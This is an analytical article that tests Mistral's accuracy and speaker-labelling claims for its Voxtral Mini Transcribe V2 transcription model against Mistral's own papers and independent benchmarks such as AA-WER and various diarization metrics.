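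Anyone can repeat the test to check the figures while V2 is still available. Mistral has released the multilingual normalizer that it uses for its third generation. Transcribing the test recordings for 13 languages, about 39 hours of audio, costs $7 at V2's list price.

### The lead over GPT-4o mini Transcribe

Mistral claimed that V2 was more accurate than GPT-4o mini Transcribe, which costs the same. The table supports this in 12 of the 13 languages, the exception being Hindi, where GPT-4o mini Transcribe is more accurate by almost two points. Over V2's ten best languages its lead averages 2.1 points, but two thirds of that comes from Japanese and Chinese. In the other eight the average lead is 0.9 points, and in English it is 0.33, or about 60 words in the whole test.

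The comparison has another problem. *Voxtral Realtime* lists V2 under offline models and GPT-4o mini Transcribe under "Realtime API", so OpenAI's model may have been transcribing audio as it arrived, which usually lowers accuracy. It would be fairer to compare V2 with the same OpenAI model working on finished recordings.

Mistral had already run a similar test in July 2025. *Voxtral* reports results for several rivals on the nine FLEURS languages that the first Voxtral supported, and describes sending the closed models audio in ordinary transcription requests. The table sets those results beside V2's later ones.

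| Language | V2 | GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | ElevenLabs Scribe (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.17% | 2.02% | 2.21% | 1.48% |
| Spanish | 2.63% | 2.58% | 3.17% | 3.13% |
| English | 3.32% | 3.19% | 4.64% | 3.29% |
| German | 3.54% | 3.76% | 4.74% | 4.78% |
| Portuguese | 3.56% | 3.54% | 4.23% | 4.50% |
| French | 4.32% | 4.51% | 6.17% | 5.07% |
| Dutch | 4.78% | 5.54% | 6.20% | 4.63% |
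| Hindi | 10.33% | 12.36% | 6.76% | 5.67% |
| Arabic | 13.54% | 14.02% | 25.25% | 11.58% |
| Average of nine | 5.35% | 5.72% | 7.04% | 4.90% |

Whisper's scores in these nine languages are the same to the hundredth of a point in both papers, so Mistral probably didn't change its scoring between them.

On the July figures, GPT-4o mini Transcribe is ahead of V2 by 0.02 to 0.15 points in English, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. These margins are too small to be meaningful, which suggests the two models were equally good in those languages. Across the seven European languages in the table, V2 leads by 0.12 points on the July figures and by 0.93 points with the 2026 scores for GPT-4o mini Transcribe.

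Streaming can't be the whole explanation, because switching to it wouldn't improve accuracy. Between the two papers GPT-4o mini Transcribe got worse in French and Portuguese but much better in Hindi, and its error rate on Switchboard, a collection of English phone calls, fell from 17.31% to 11.15%. OpenAI may have updated the model, in which case the July figures don't describe the version compared with V2 in February. V2 was clearly better in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, by margins probably too large for streaming to account for. For recordings in English or another European language, Mistral's own figures give buyers little reason to choose one model over the other.

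V2 beats Gemini 2.5 Flash in eight of the nine languages and loses to it only in Hindi. In Hindi, V2 also trails GPT-4o mini Transcribe's 2026 score and the first Scribe, and two of these three rivals lead it by more than three points. These results conflict with the claim in Mistral's announcement that V2's performance outside English "significantly outpaces competitors". Neither paper has scores for AssemblyAI or Deepgram, so only the announcement supports the claim that V2 beats them.

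### Results on phone calls and other speech

Mistral also tested V2 on short and long English recordings and on Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of sentences read aloud in many languages. The table gives the averages from *Voxtral Realtime*.

| Test | V2 | GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Scribe v2 Realtime | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, short | 7.27% | 7.93% | 7.33% | 8.39% |
| English, long | 7.11% | 7.97% | 7.43% | 7.97% |
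| FLEURS (13 languages) | 5.90% | 7.95% | 8.34% | 8.23% |
| Common Voice | 8.07% | 12.85% | 20.85% | 14.25% |

V2 has the lowest average on every test. Its English average is about 7%, more than twice its English score on FLEURS. The short English recordings come from ten collections, and V2's error rates on them range from 1.60% on clear audiobook readings to about eight times that, 12.74%, on CallHome, a set of phone calls. A call centre that planned for 360 errors an hour based on the 4% headline figure should expect closer to 1,150.

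Error rates can also differ widely between recordings on the same subject. Of the two collections of financial audio among the ten, V2 scores 1.74% on SPGISpeech and 10.67% on Earnings-22, whose compilers wanted to test how well systems handle accents. Some of the errors counted on Earnings-22 are mistakes in the reference transcripts, which Artificial Analysis has corrected for its own tests, but a sixfold gap is too large for those mistakes to be the main cause.

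For the tests on long recordings, Mistral's researchers cut hour-long earnings calls into ten-minute pieces to stay within the limits of rival services. V2's word error rates on the two sets of pieces were 9.81% and 11.69%. These results are weak evidence of how accurate V2 is over a three-hour recording, the length that Mistral advertises.

The Common Voice average leaves out Arabic, where V2's word error rate is 46.06%. Mistral says it did this because every model it tested had an error rate above 45% in Arabic. Including Arabic would raise V2's average to 10.99%. Such high error rates across every model may well mean the test is flawed, so leaving it out is defensible, and Mistral was open about this omission in a way that it wasn't with the ten languages.

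V2 was only slightly more accurate than the model it replaced, with an average word error rate of 5.35% on the nine FLEURS languages, against 5.54% for the first Voxtral Mini Transcribe. It did slightly worse on six of the seven short English collections that appear in both papers. Its biggest gain was in Arabic on Common Voice, where the error rate fell from 62.01% to 46.06%. Customers who upgraded for English got speaker labels and a custom vocabulary but about the same number of errors, although Mistral had advertised "significant improvements" in transcription quality.

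### What Mistral's figures show about ElevenLabs

Scribe v2 Realtime, in the table above, is a streaming product, separate from the batch version of Scribe v2 that Mistral said V2 matched. *Voxtral Realtime* has no results for the batch version, so V2's 8.07% on Common Voice, against 20.85% for Scribe v2 Realtime, does not show that V2 beats Scribe v2. In German, Scribe v2 Realtime scores 16.60% on that test, while the original batch version of Scribe scored 3.52%.

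Assuming ElevenLabs didn't make its product worse, the first Scribe is a better guide to what batch Scribe v2 can do. On FLEURS, the first Scribe averages a 4.90% word error rate over nine languages, and Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 averages 5.35%. Voxtral is ahead in French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and the first Scribe is far ahead in Hindi. Over the seven short English collections, they are about equal, averaging 6.4% for the first Scribe and 6.5% for Voxtral. These results are roughly what Mistral claimed.

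On harder audio, such as the ten-minute pieces of earnings calls, the first Scribe was more accurate than V2. Its word error rates were 7.39% and 9.16%, and V2's were more than two points higher on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat V2 there, with 8.09% and 10.80%. On Common Voice, the first Scribe made fewer errors than V2 in English and all six other European languages, but more in Hindi and Arabic.

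By Mistral's own measurements, ElevenLabs' previous model was already better than V2 at transcribing earnings calls before Scribe v2 was released. V2 could still match Scribe v2 on the ten languages behind the 4% figure, since it handles sentences read aloud in European languages well. For a company that wants its calls transcribed, the claim looks doubtful, and a proper test would run both batch services on the same calls.

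## Independent tests of accuracy in English

Artificial Analysis has tested V2 and its rivals on earnings calls and several hours of other English speech. On its *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in late November 2026, V2 had a word error rate of 3.6% and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had 2.2%. The four rivals that Mistral said V2 beats had between 3.8% and 5.2%. So in English, Mistral was right about those four, though one was very close, and wrong about ElevenLabs.

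### How AA-WER works

Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes the company's accuracy score, AA-WER, which comes from about eight hours of English audio in three sets.

| Set | Recordings | Length of each | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk (requests to voice assistants, call centres and the like) | 469 | 8–109 seconds | 250 minutes | 50% |
| VoxPopuli (European Parliament speeches) | 628 | 5–38 seconds | 119 minutes | 25% |
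| Earnings-22 (company earnings calls) | 6 | 14–22 minutes | 115 minutes | 25% |

In February 2026, Scribe v2's error rates were 1.6% on AgentTalk, 1.8% on the parliamentary speeches and 4.1% on the earnings calls. Its AA-WER was therefore:

0.5 × 1.6% + 0.25 × 1.8% + 0.25 × 4.1% = 2.3%

For AgentTalk, Artificial Analysis recruited people to read scripted requests aloud on their own devices, most often into a laptop's built-in microphone. The speakers come from 17 accent groups. About 30% of the recordings have background noise, and a quarter use an assigned speaking style, such as fast, quiet or slightly out of breath. In one sample, a caller giving an account number gets a letter wrong and starts again. Speech like this is harder to transcribe than a sentence from Wikipedia.

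Artificial Analysis keeps AgentTalk private so that a model can't score well just because its developer trained it on the test, which is a risk with FLEURS and the two public sets. The protection isn't perfect, because Artificial Analysis has to upload the audio to every service it tests, and the other half of the score comes from public recordings. Keeping AgentTalk private also prevents outsiders from checking its transcripts for mistakes.

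The index covers only English, one of V2's 13 languages, so it is almost no help in judging accuracy in the other 12. Half of it is people reading from a script. Artificial Analysis used to include AMI, a collection of meetings recorded through a distant microphone, but dropped it because the transcripts had too many mistakes to fix. The longest recording is 22 minutes. The scoring ignores capital letters, punctuation and who said what.

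### The November 2026 results

The last column below assumes 9,000 words in an hour of speech.

| Service | AA-WER | Errors per hour of speech |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 198 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small | 2.8% | 252 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 3.6% | 324 |
| AssemblyAI Universal | 3.8% | 342 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 4.5% | 405 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 459 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2% | 468 |

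V2 scores better than all four rivals named in Mistral's claim. The comparisons with AssemblyAI and Deepgram are especially useful because Mistral's research papers have no scores for either.

Mistral compared V2 with fairly weak models, which helped it compare well. AssemblyAI also sells Universal-3 Pro, which scores 3.1%, and Google sells Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 2.9%. Both were already on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 18 February, two weeks after V2's launch. VentureBeat had reported a broader claim from Mistral that V2 was more accurate than any model from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Deepgram. For English, the claim was wrong about Google and AssemblyAI almost immediately, but right about Amazon Transcribe (4.1%) and OpenAI's larger GPT-4o Transcribe (4.0%).

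The comparison with ElevenLabs is much worse for Mistral. On AA-WER, V2 makes about 64% more errors than Scribe v2, or 126 more in every hour of speech, so Mistral's claim that V2 was "matching on quality" doesn't hold on this test. Mistral may have meant the average of ten languages on FLEURS, where V2 and the previous version of Scribe were about equal in English too. But it didn't limit the claim to sentences read aloud from Wikipedia, which FLEURS uses, so a customer with English recordings would reasonably have taken it to apply to them.

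Voxtral Small, which Mistral released in July 2025, is more accurate than V2, with a word error rate of 2.8%. The Decoder's *Mistral unveils Voxtral, an open source speech model* gives Voxtral Small's size as 24 billion parameters, against 3 billion for the first Voxtral Mini, and larger speech models tend to make fewer mistakes. So when Mistral advertised V2 as having "the lowest word error rate", it was already selling a model with a lower rate, at least in English.

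The first Voxtral Mini scores 3.8% when the hosting company DeepInfra runs it, only 0.2 points behind V2. In Mistral's own tests, English accuracy also hardly changed between the two generations.

### Mistakes in the reference transcripts

A word error rate is only as accurate as the reference transcript, and the usual transcripts of VoxPopuli and Earnings-22 contain many mistakes. For example, one parliamentary speaker says "third countries", meaning countries outside the European Union, but the original transcript had "third counties", so any service that transcribed the word correctly was marked wrong. Artificial Analysis checked both sets by hand and corrected the transcripts to match the audio.

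Correcting mistakes in the old transcripts cut the average model's error rate by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and by 5.6 points on the earnings calls. The 5.6-point drop is larger than the entire error rate, 4.1%, of the best service, Scribe v2, on the corrected earnings calls.

The corrections did not lower every service's error rate by the same 5.6 points, so they could change the ranking. On VoxPopuli, Rev AI's error rate fell by 5.4 points while that of Google's Chirp 2 rose by 1.4, which moved the gap between them by almost seven points even though neither service's output had changed. On the combined index, where each public set counts for a quarter, the corrections improved the average model's score by about 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 or 2.8 for the two first-generation Voxtral models and 2.9 for Whisper Large v3. Errors in the original reference transcripts could therefore raise or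 lower a model's score by about half a point relative to its competitors.

This is a reason to distrust small gaps in Mistral's own English results, which cite the original datasets. *Voxtral Realtime* reports scores of 6.81% for V2 and 6.79% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe on VoxPopuli, and the reverse order on Earnings-22, with 10.67% for V2 and 10.69% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe. Both gaps are 0.02 points, too small to be reliable if a correction changes scores by several points and affects each model differently.

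Corrected transcripts can still contain mistakes, and Artificial Analysis describes its own as a best effort. Durmus, Cen and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in the same earnings calls. In *Contextual Earnings-22*, they changed at least one word in 29.5% of the short-clip transcripts they compared before and after review. One original transcript had a company's "CSO" presenting the financial results, when the speaker had said "CFO".

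### Gaps of half a point

Whisper Large v3 is free to download, so several companies run it and charge for access. On AA-WER it scores 4.1% at fal.ai, 4.5% at Together AI and 10.1% at Replicate. Deepgram's Nova-3 scores 5.2% from Deepgram and 4.8% through the telecoms company Telnyx. The scores might differ because companies split the audio or configure the model differently, and those differences matter to customers. V2's lead over AssemblyAI Universal is 0.2 points, half the difference between fal.ai's and Together AI's scores for the same Whisper model.

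Luck also affects the results on the earnings calls, because there are only six. If a service left out one minute of one call, it would miss one minute in 115, or 0.9% of the words in the set. That would add about 0.2 points to its AA-WER, enough to erase V2's lead over Universal.

Scores also change when testers revise the rules for what counts as the same word. Artificial Analysis revised its rules in April and May 2026, for example to accept both "-12%" and "negative twelve percent". Between February and November, Voxtral Small's score fell from 3.0% to 2.8% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 3.2% to 2.9%. The new rules are probably the main reason, although Mistral and Google could have updated the models.

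Artificial Analysis publishes 95% confidence intervals for its speaker-labelling index but mentions none for AA-WER, so readers have to judge which gaps are real. It seems safest to treat V2 and Universal as equally accurate. A gap of half a point is weak evidence of a difference at best. V2's 0.9-point lead over GPT-4o mini Transcribe is probably real. Its leads of about 1.5 points over Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nova-3 are more likely to be real, as is its 1.4-point deficit to Scribe v2.

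### Whether V2 heard the earnings calls whole

Artificial Analysis normally sends each earnings call to a service as one file. If the service can't take a file that long or times out, the testers split the call into pieces of about nine minutes and score the combined transcript. A note on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists the services that needed this, including "Voxtral Mini Transcribe", without a version number.

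It isn't clear whether this means V2. The same page lists V2 as "Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2", which suggests that the name without a number refers to the first generation. But the results don't include the first generation, though they do include the other three services that the note lists for nine-minute pieces.

The published time limits don't show which model the note refers to, because both models should have been able to handle a 22-minute call. Mistral says V2 accepts up to three hours per request, and The Decoder reported that the first generation accepted 30 minutes. Whichever model it was, it seems to have had trouble with files it was supposed to handle. The note more likely refers to the first generation, but only Artificial Analysis could confirm that.

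The answer would hardly affect the ranking, because the calls make up a quarter of the index. Even if cutting the calls changed V2's error rate on them by a full point, its AA-WER would move by only 0.25 points. GPT-4o mini Transcribe, one of the four rivals, also received the calls in pieces.

Whether Artificial Analysis cut up the calls it gave V2 matters more for long recordings. Mistral cut its own test calls into ten-minute pieces, and if Artificial Analysis also cut V2's calls, no published English result tests V2 on anything much longer than ten minutes. Even if V2 received the calls whole, a 22-minute call is much shorter than a three-hour recording.

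### Services that are equal until somebody whispers

Two services with the same score can also fail in very different ways. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven streaming systems in October and November 2026 by playing them dictated messages in real time. One person read 73 English messages in a quiet room, 17 with a fan running and 16 in a whisper. The study did not test V2 or any other Mistral system.

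In the quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3%. On the whispered messages, Zoom's error rate was 34.7% and OpenAI's was 8.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from missing words. Zoom left out about 28% of what the speaker whispered, and OpenAI about 1%.

Sixteen messages from one speaker are not much evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 to 52 points. But the researchers then tested the services on recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. Zoom's error rate rose from 0.9% on the normal readings to 25.0% on the whispered ones, while OpenAI's rose from 1.3% to 2.1%. Two of AssemblyAI's streaming models also lost words, though fewer, with error rates of about 8%.

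Speakers in AA-WER sometimes talk quietly but don't whisper. V2's 3.6% error rate therefore doesn't show how well it would transcribe a doctor whispering notes on a ward at night, just as Zoom's 7.4% didn't show how well it would handle whispers.

The study also shows that error rates depend heavily on what the tester accepts as the correct text. Scribe v2 Realtime, ElevenLabs' streaming model, had an error rate of 12.8% in the quiet room, almost the worst of the eleven. Mansoor and colleagues scored it against the script, the message the speaker intended to send, so any repeats and self-corrections that the speaker added and the model transcribed counted as errors. Against a record of what the speaker said, its error rate was 8.8%, and most of those errors were extra words that nobody had spoken. When the researchers turned on a setting that removes fillers, repeats and false starts, its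 error rate against the script fell to 5.1%. Artificial Analysis keeps genuine repetitions in its reference transcripts, so a service that removes them scores worse. That method suits court reporting, while scoring against the script is more useful for someone dictating emails.

The researchers also played recordings that switch from one language to another. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and the researchers' own copy of Whisper dropped whatever wasn't in English 86–99% of the time. Selecting both languages cut this to 33–46%. GPT-Live-Transcribe dropped it at most 20% of the time, even with only English selected. V2 also has a language setting, and Mistral advises users to specify the language when they know it. A developer whose callers switch between, say, French and Arabic should first try a few recordings with and without a language specified.

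### What a custom vocabulary does

Names make up a small part of most speech, but people are especially likely to notice errors in them. In the dictation study, 183 of the 10,776 words in the English messages belonged to names of people, products or apps. Without a custom vocabulary, Deepgram's Nova-3 got 81% of these words right, compared with 91% of other words. If a custom vocabulary had corrected all of the roughly 34 errors in names, Nova-3's word error rate would have fallen by only 0.3 percentage points, a difference too small for AA-WER to reliably separate two services.

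Mistral hasn't explained how V2 uses a customer's list of terms, but in December 2026 it described how V2's successor does. The successor receives the recording as a series of numerical codes, 12.5 for each second of sound, followed by a marker and the customer's list. It then writes the transcript one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, including the list. If a word could be either "Chaplin" or "Joplin" and the list contains "Joplin", the model becomes more likely to write "Joplin".

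V2 probably works in a similar way. Its successor accepts whole sentences as context, while the V2 example in Mistral's developer guide has only words and short phrases, with underscores in place of spaces ("wounded_warriors"). Most of the example's 17 terms are ordinary English words, such as "democracy" and "refugees", which any decent speech model can spell, so it doesn't show much about how well the feature works. Neither the guide nor the launch announcement gives a figure for the feature's effect.

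The best measurements are of other companies' services. Durmus and colleagues at Argmax tested six systems, including their company's own and services from Deepgram, AssemblyAI and OpenAI. They used 15-second clips from earnings calls in which somebody mentions a person, company or product by name. The main test used 630 clips with 1,259 such mentions. Each system transcribed each clip without a list of names, with a list of only the names in that clip, and with a list of names from the whole hour-long call.

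All six systems did better on the names when they had a list. Their overall word error rates changed much less, and OpenAI's got worse. Short, accurate lists worked better than long ones, because some systems inserted names from the long list that nobody had said.

Giving a system a list of names sometimes caused serious errors. Given the company name "Sify", the free version of Whisper spelled it correctly but wrote it more than a dozen times in a row and lost most of the sentence. Without the list, it had written "SIFI" and got nearly everything else right. OpenAI's paid service, given the names "Citi", "Samarth" and "Agarwal", produced the transcript in Swedish. When a speaker said good morning to Johan, Argmax's own system wrote "Julien", which was also on the list. This last kind of error is the most worrying for a business because the transcript still reads well.

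None of this proves that V2 has the same faults. V2's successor learned to use word lists during training, and a model trained that way may well be less prone to them than Whisper, whose users put the names into a general-purpose prompt. Still, V2's limit of 100 terms may matter less than it seems. A hospital with 800 drug names would probably do better to send only the cardiology department's 60 with a cardiology recording, even if V2 accepted all 800. It would also help to transcribe a few recordings with and without the list and look for drugs that appear only when the list is used.

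### Noise, accents, medicine and other languages

AA-WER is the only substantial independent test of V2's word accuracy that is easy to find, and it combines accents, noise and jargon in one number. AgentTalk has speakers from 17 accent groups, but a company with a call centre in Manila or Glasgow can't tell from a score of 3.6% how accurately V2 transcribes its staff.

Mistral said at launch that V2 "maintains transcription accuracy" on factory floors and in busy call centres, but gave no figure. The closest figure is in *Voxtral Realtime*, which reports results on CHiME-4, a collection of sentences read aloud in places such as buses and cafés. V2's error rate there is 10.42%, compared with 10.88% for Whisper, 11.08% for GPT-4o mini Transcribe and 11.59% for Scribe v2 Realtime. V2 is the most accurate of the four, but its lead over Whisper, which is free, is only about half a percentage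 point. Its error rate is also more than six times its 1.60% on clear audiobooks, so the claim that it maintains accuracy in noise looks too strong.

Background speech can cause far more errors than traffic noise. Mansoor and colleagues also tried recordings made with a distant microphone while several other people talked, and their systems' error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%. There is no comparable figure for V2. A busy open-plan call centre has some of the same problem, although headset microphones help a lot.

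For the 12 languages other than English, buyers have only Mistral's own results. An outside check would be most useful for Arabic, Korean and Hindi, where V2 was weakest on Mistral's figures.

Medical speech is another gap. AgentTalk includes healthcare, but industry jargon of all kinds, including finance, law and engineering, makes up only 15% of the set. A hospital that wants an error rate for its own consultations will have to measure it. Transcribing ten hours of them with V2 costs $1.80, but paying someone who knows the drug names to transcribe the same recordings accurately by hand, for comparison, costs more.

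## Speaker labels: how well V2 tells who said what

A hospital testing V2 on its own consultations should check the speaker labels as well as the words. If a transcript gets every word right but attributes a patient's "I stopped taking the tablets in March" to the doctor, readers may think the patient still takes them. Meeting transcripts have the same problem, since a promise to send the contract by Friday is not much use under the wrong name. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), researchers at the company Foyer, point out in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* that a missing word only loses information, while a word under the wrong speaker can attach a commitment to somebody who never made it.

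V2 labels speakers at no extra charge, but the labels are one of its weaker features. In October 2026 Mistral published a comparison that used recorded conversations and counted wrong words and wrong speakers together. V2's error rate was 30.9%, compared with 23.0% for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2.

### How a service labels speakers

Diarization software tells people apart by their voices. Some services transcribe the recording, work out separately which stretches belong to the same voice, and then match the two by time. Others build the labelling into the speech model, which is how Mistral describes V2's successor. When a customer turns diarization on, that model writes speaker numbers, with a start and end time for each speaker, in the same stream as the words. V2 may well do something similar.

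Speaker labels are anonymous. The service returns something like "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", and the customer's software or staff must work out which one is, for example, the doctor.

Overlapping speech is especially hard to label. Vispute and colleagues note that ElevenLabs, AssemblyAI, Deepgram and OpenAI name one speaker for each word or segment and don't separately record when two people talk at once. V2 usually transcribes only one of the two, so the other person's words can't be labelled.

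### One phone call and four error rates

Testers measure speaker labels in several ways, which can give different results even for one short phone call. Suppose an agent asks, "Would you like me to renew your plan for another year?" and the customer says "Yes". The agent asks, "Which card?" The customer says "Let me look", pauses for two seconds and then adds "the blue one". Assume these 20 words take eight seconds to say, including half a second for "Yes".

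Diarization error rate (DER) measures time:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) ÷ total speaking time × 100%

Missed speech is time when somebody talks but the service marks nobody as talking. A false alarm is the reverse. Speaker confusion is time when the service attributes speech to the wrong person.

Word diarization error rate (WDER) measures words. Artificial Analysis defines it as:

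WDER = (words under the wrong speaker + missed words) ÷ scored words in the reference × 100%

A word counts as missed if the service labels nobody as speaking when someone says it. The spelling of the word doesn't matter.

The third measure is concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate, or cpWER. The scoring program joins all of each person's words into one string, and does the same for each label in the service's transcript. It then pairs labels with people in the way that gives the fewest errors, because "speaker 1" could be either the agent or the customer. With that pairing, it calculates the word error rate in the usual way.

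The table scores three transcripts of the call, each with a single mistake, and adds ordinary WER for comparison.

| The mistake | WER | DER | WDER | cpWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's "Yes" is under the agent | 0% | 6.25% | 5% | 10% |
| The customer's two-second pause counts as speech | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| "Renew" comes out as "review" | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

In the first transcript, the customer never agrees to the renewal, which could be a serious problem if the company later has to prove consent. WER doesn't count this mistake. cpWER counts it twice, because the agent's string has an extra word and the customer's is missing one. The second transcript would look perfect to a reader, but its DER is four times that of the first. The third has a recognition error, which only WER and cpWER count.

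A cpWER of 30.9% can therefore overstate the share of words the service got wrong. If most of the errors are words assigned to the wrong speaker, that share could be closer to 15%.

### What Mistral claimed in February and measured in October

At launch, according to OODA Loop's *Mistral surcharges voice AI with new models*, Mistral said the new models had "state-of-the-art transcription quality, speaker diarization, and timestamps". In that form the claim has no metric, score or rival attached to it, so it is hard to test directly. The best available check is the October comparison, which Mistral published to promote its third generation:

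| Service | cpWER |
|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 18.4% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 18.6% |
| Pyannote Orchestrator (Precision 3) | 19.0% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 20.3% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 23.0% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 38.4% |

Not all of these are fair comparisons for a model released in February. Microsoft's model is apparently MAI-Transcribe-2, which launched in September with speaker labels as a new feature, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026). But Scribe v2 came out a month before V2, and V2 made about a third more errors. Unless ElevenLabs has greatly improved Scribe v2 since then, V2's speaker-labelled transcripts weren't state of the art by this measure at launch.

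Mistral had a motive to make its old model look bad, because that would make V2 look like a bigger improvement. But it had no motive to make ElevenLabs look good, so it seems safe to believe that V2 did worse than ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 on these recordings, though the size of the gap is less certain.

The 7.9-point gap includes wrong words as well as wrong speaker labels, because cpWER counts both. Mistral's average doesn't show how much each contributed. Scribe v2 also gets more words right, at least on the English recordings behind AA-WER. The gap in words may be wider on conversations recorded through a distant microphone, which are much harder than most of those recordings.

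Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has a lower word error rate than V2 on AA-WER, at 2.6%, but its cpWER was 7.5 points higher in Mistral's test. A buyer who chose it over V2 for board meetings because of its word accuracy might therefore get a less reliable record of who said what.

The figures are averages over five public test sets, each with equal weight. Switchboard and CallHome contain phone calls, and AISHELL-4 contains meetings in Mandarin. The other two sets contain the same English meetings from the AMI collection, recorded by headset microphones in one set and by a single distant microphone in the other. The AMI meetings make up 40% of the score. Artificial Analysis dropped the collection because of mistakes in its transcripts, which could have affected V2 and Scribe v2 differently. But the mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If V2 equalled Scribe v2 on four of the sets, it would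 have to trail by almost 40 points on the fifth to finish 7.9 points behind overall.

The average doesn't show how V2 did on the phone calls alone, which is what a call centre would most like to know. It also doesn't cover long recordings. Mistral used 30-minute versions of the AMI and AISHELL meetings so that every rival could process them, but V2 accepts recordings of up to three hours. In a long recording, the service has to recognize somebody who last spoke an hour ago, and errors of that kind could be more common than the October figures suggest.

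### The argument over timing

Mistral chose cpWER deliberately, arguing in a technical post of 1 December that timing-based measures have shortcomings and that testers should prefer transcript-based ones. Mistral isn't neutral, since its new models do very well on the measure it recommends. But Artificial Analysis, which has no speech model to sell, has also decided against ranking services by DER.

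Artificial Analysis objects to DER because transcription services return words with times and labels, while DER needs continuous stretches of speech. The tester has to build those stretches by joining neighbouring words, and DER then "mostly scores how each API times its words rather than who it says spoke".

Oexle, Kondrat and Yoshioka (2026), in *DER vs. cpWER*, show how large this effect can be. They work at AssemblyAI, and took one of its transcripts of a real meeting, with 3,799 words and about four speakers. Their scoring program joined two words from the same speaker into one stretch if the pause between them was short enough. They changed only the longest pause that it would bridge:

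| Longest pause bridged | DER | Missed speech | False alarms | Speaker confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 47.8% | 44.7% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 1 second | 32.3% | 29.1% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 seconds | 14.5% | 8.4% | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 19.0% | 3.6% | 14.1% | 1.3% |

The words and labels are identical in every row. With the 0.25-second rule, a common default, the program counted every pause for breath as speech the service had missed. With no limit, it made the opposite error and counted real silences as speech.

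AssemblyAI has an interest here as well, because its services time words tightly and, according to the paper, the default rule penalizes such services most. But the Foyer study found the same thing with other companies' products. On its office meetings, Deepgram's Nova-3 had a slightly lower DER than Scribe v2 with a 0.25-second rule (42.0% against 44.1%), but a slightly higher one with a three-second rule (38.2% against 37.4%). The gap in cpWER was much larger, with Nova-3 at 55.1% and Scribe v2 at 33.6%.

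Mistral's February claim could still be true if the company measured V2 by DER. V2 could have beaten Scribe v2 on that metric and then lost to it on cpWER in October, even if neither model changed.

DER can also make a bad transcript look good. Oexle and colleagues wrote a deliberately faulty transcript of a 30-second clip from a dinner party. They assigned several short reactions ("yeah", "a bear") to the wrong guests and merged one guest, who spoke only once, into another. The transcript's DER was only 15.1%, because the wrong labels covered so few seconds, but its cpWER was 30.7%. They chose a clip full of quick reactions to make the point, so the difference would usually be smaller, but mislabeling a one-word answer from a customer or a patient can matter more than mislabeling a minute of small talk.

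Some versions of the AMI reference count laughter as speech, which can change the DER. In one clip with 11 seconds of laughter, Oexle and colleagues' example transcript had a DER of 23.4% with laughter in the reference and 1.1% without it.

Still, there are good reasons to keep DER. Unlike cpWER, it can score diarization software that returns only a timeline of speakers, with no words. Such software supplies its own stretches of speech, so the tester doesn't have to build them from words. pyannoteAI, which sells diarization, calls DER the main measure in *Top 7 speaker diarization APIs and models in 2026*, though it adds that WDER is usually closer to what users experience.

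DER also lets researchers study speaker labels without transcription errors affecting the score. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* used it to compare five systems on 196.6 hours of audio in English, Mandarin, German, Japanese and Spanish. The best had a DER of 11.2%, and missed speech was the main cause of error. A cpWER comparison would have needed accurate transcripts in all five languages, and a system that transcribed Japanese poorly would have seemed bad at telling voices apart, even if it did that well.

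Much of the case against DER applies only to reporting it as one number. In the AssemblyAI meeting, speaker confusion stayed at about 1% whatever the rule for pauses, so looking at DER's three parts separately would have shown that nearly all the labels were correct. DER also accounts for timing, which matters to some customers. A sales manager who wants to know how long each person talked on a call needs the start and end of each turn, and cpWER ignores both.

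For people who will read the transcript, though, cpWER or WDER is the better guide. cpWER is also easier to measure yourself, because the reference transcript needs only the right words under the right speakers. Oexle and colleagues estimate that this makes a test set about ten times cheaper to build than the precisely timed one that DER requires. They also recommend checking the number of speakers, because a wrong count, such as three people in a four-person meeting, affects everything built on the transcript.

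### The Artificial Analysis Diarization Index

Artificial Analysis now runs an independent test of speaker labels, the Diarization Index, which ranks services by WDER. It uses 97 English conversations, most of them unpublished, with two to eight speakers each. They last two to nine minutes each and total about 6.8 hours. The set includes both real and synthetic speech. About two hours come from NOTSOFAR-1, a public collection of office meetings in which everyone shares one microphone.

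Each service gets every conversation whole, without being told how many people are talking. Artificial Analysis divides the conversations into three groups by number of speakers and averages the results:

Diarization Index = (WDER with 2 speakers + WDER with 3–4 + WDER with 5–8) ÷ 3

A service that assigned 2% of words to the wrong speaker in recordings with two speakers, 5% with three or four and 14% with more would have an average error rate of 7%. That average would overstate the errors for a call centre, where nearly every conversation has two people, and understate them for a company that records large meetings. The result for the group that matches a buyer's own recordings is more useful.

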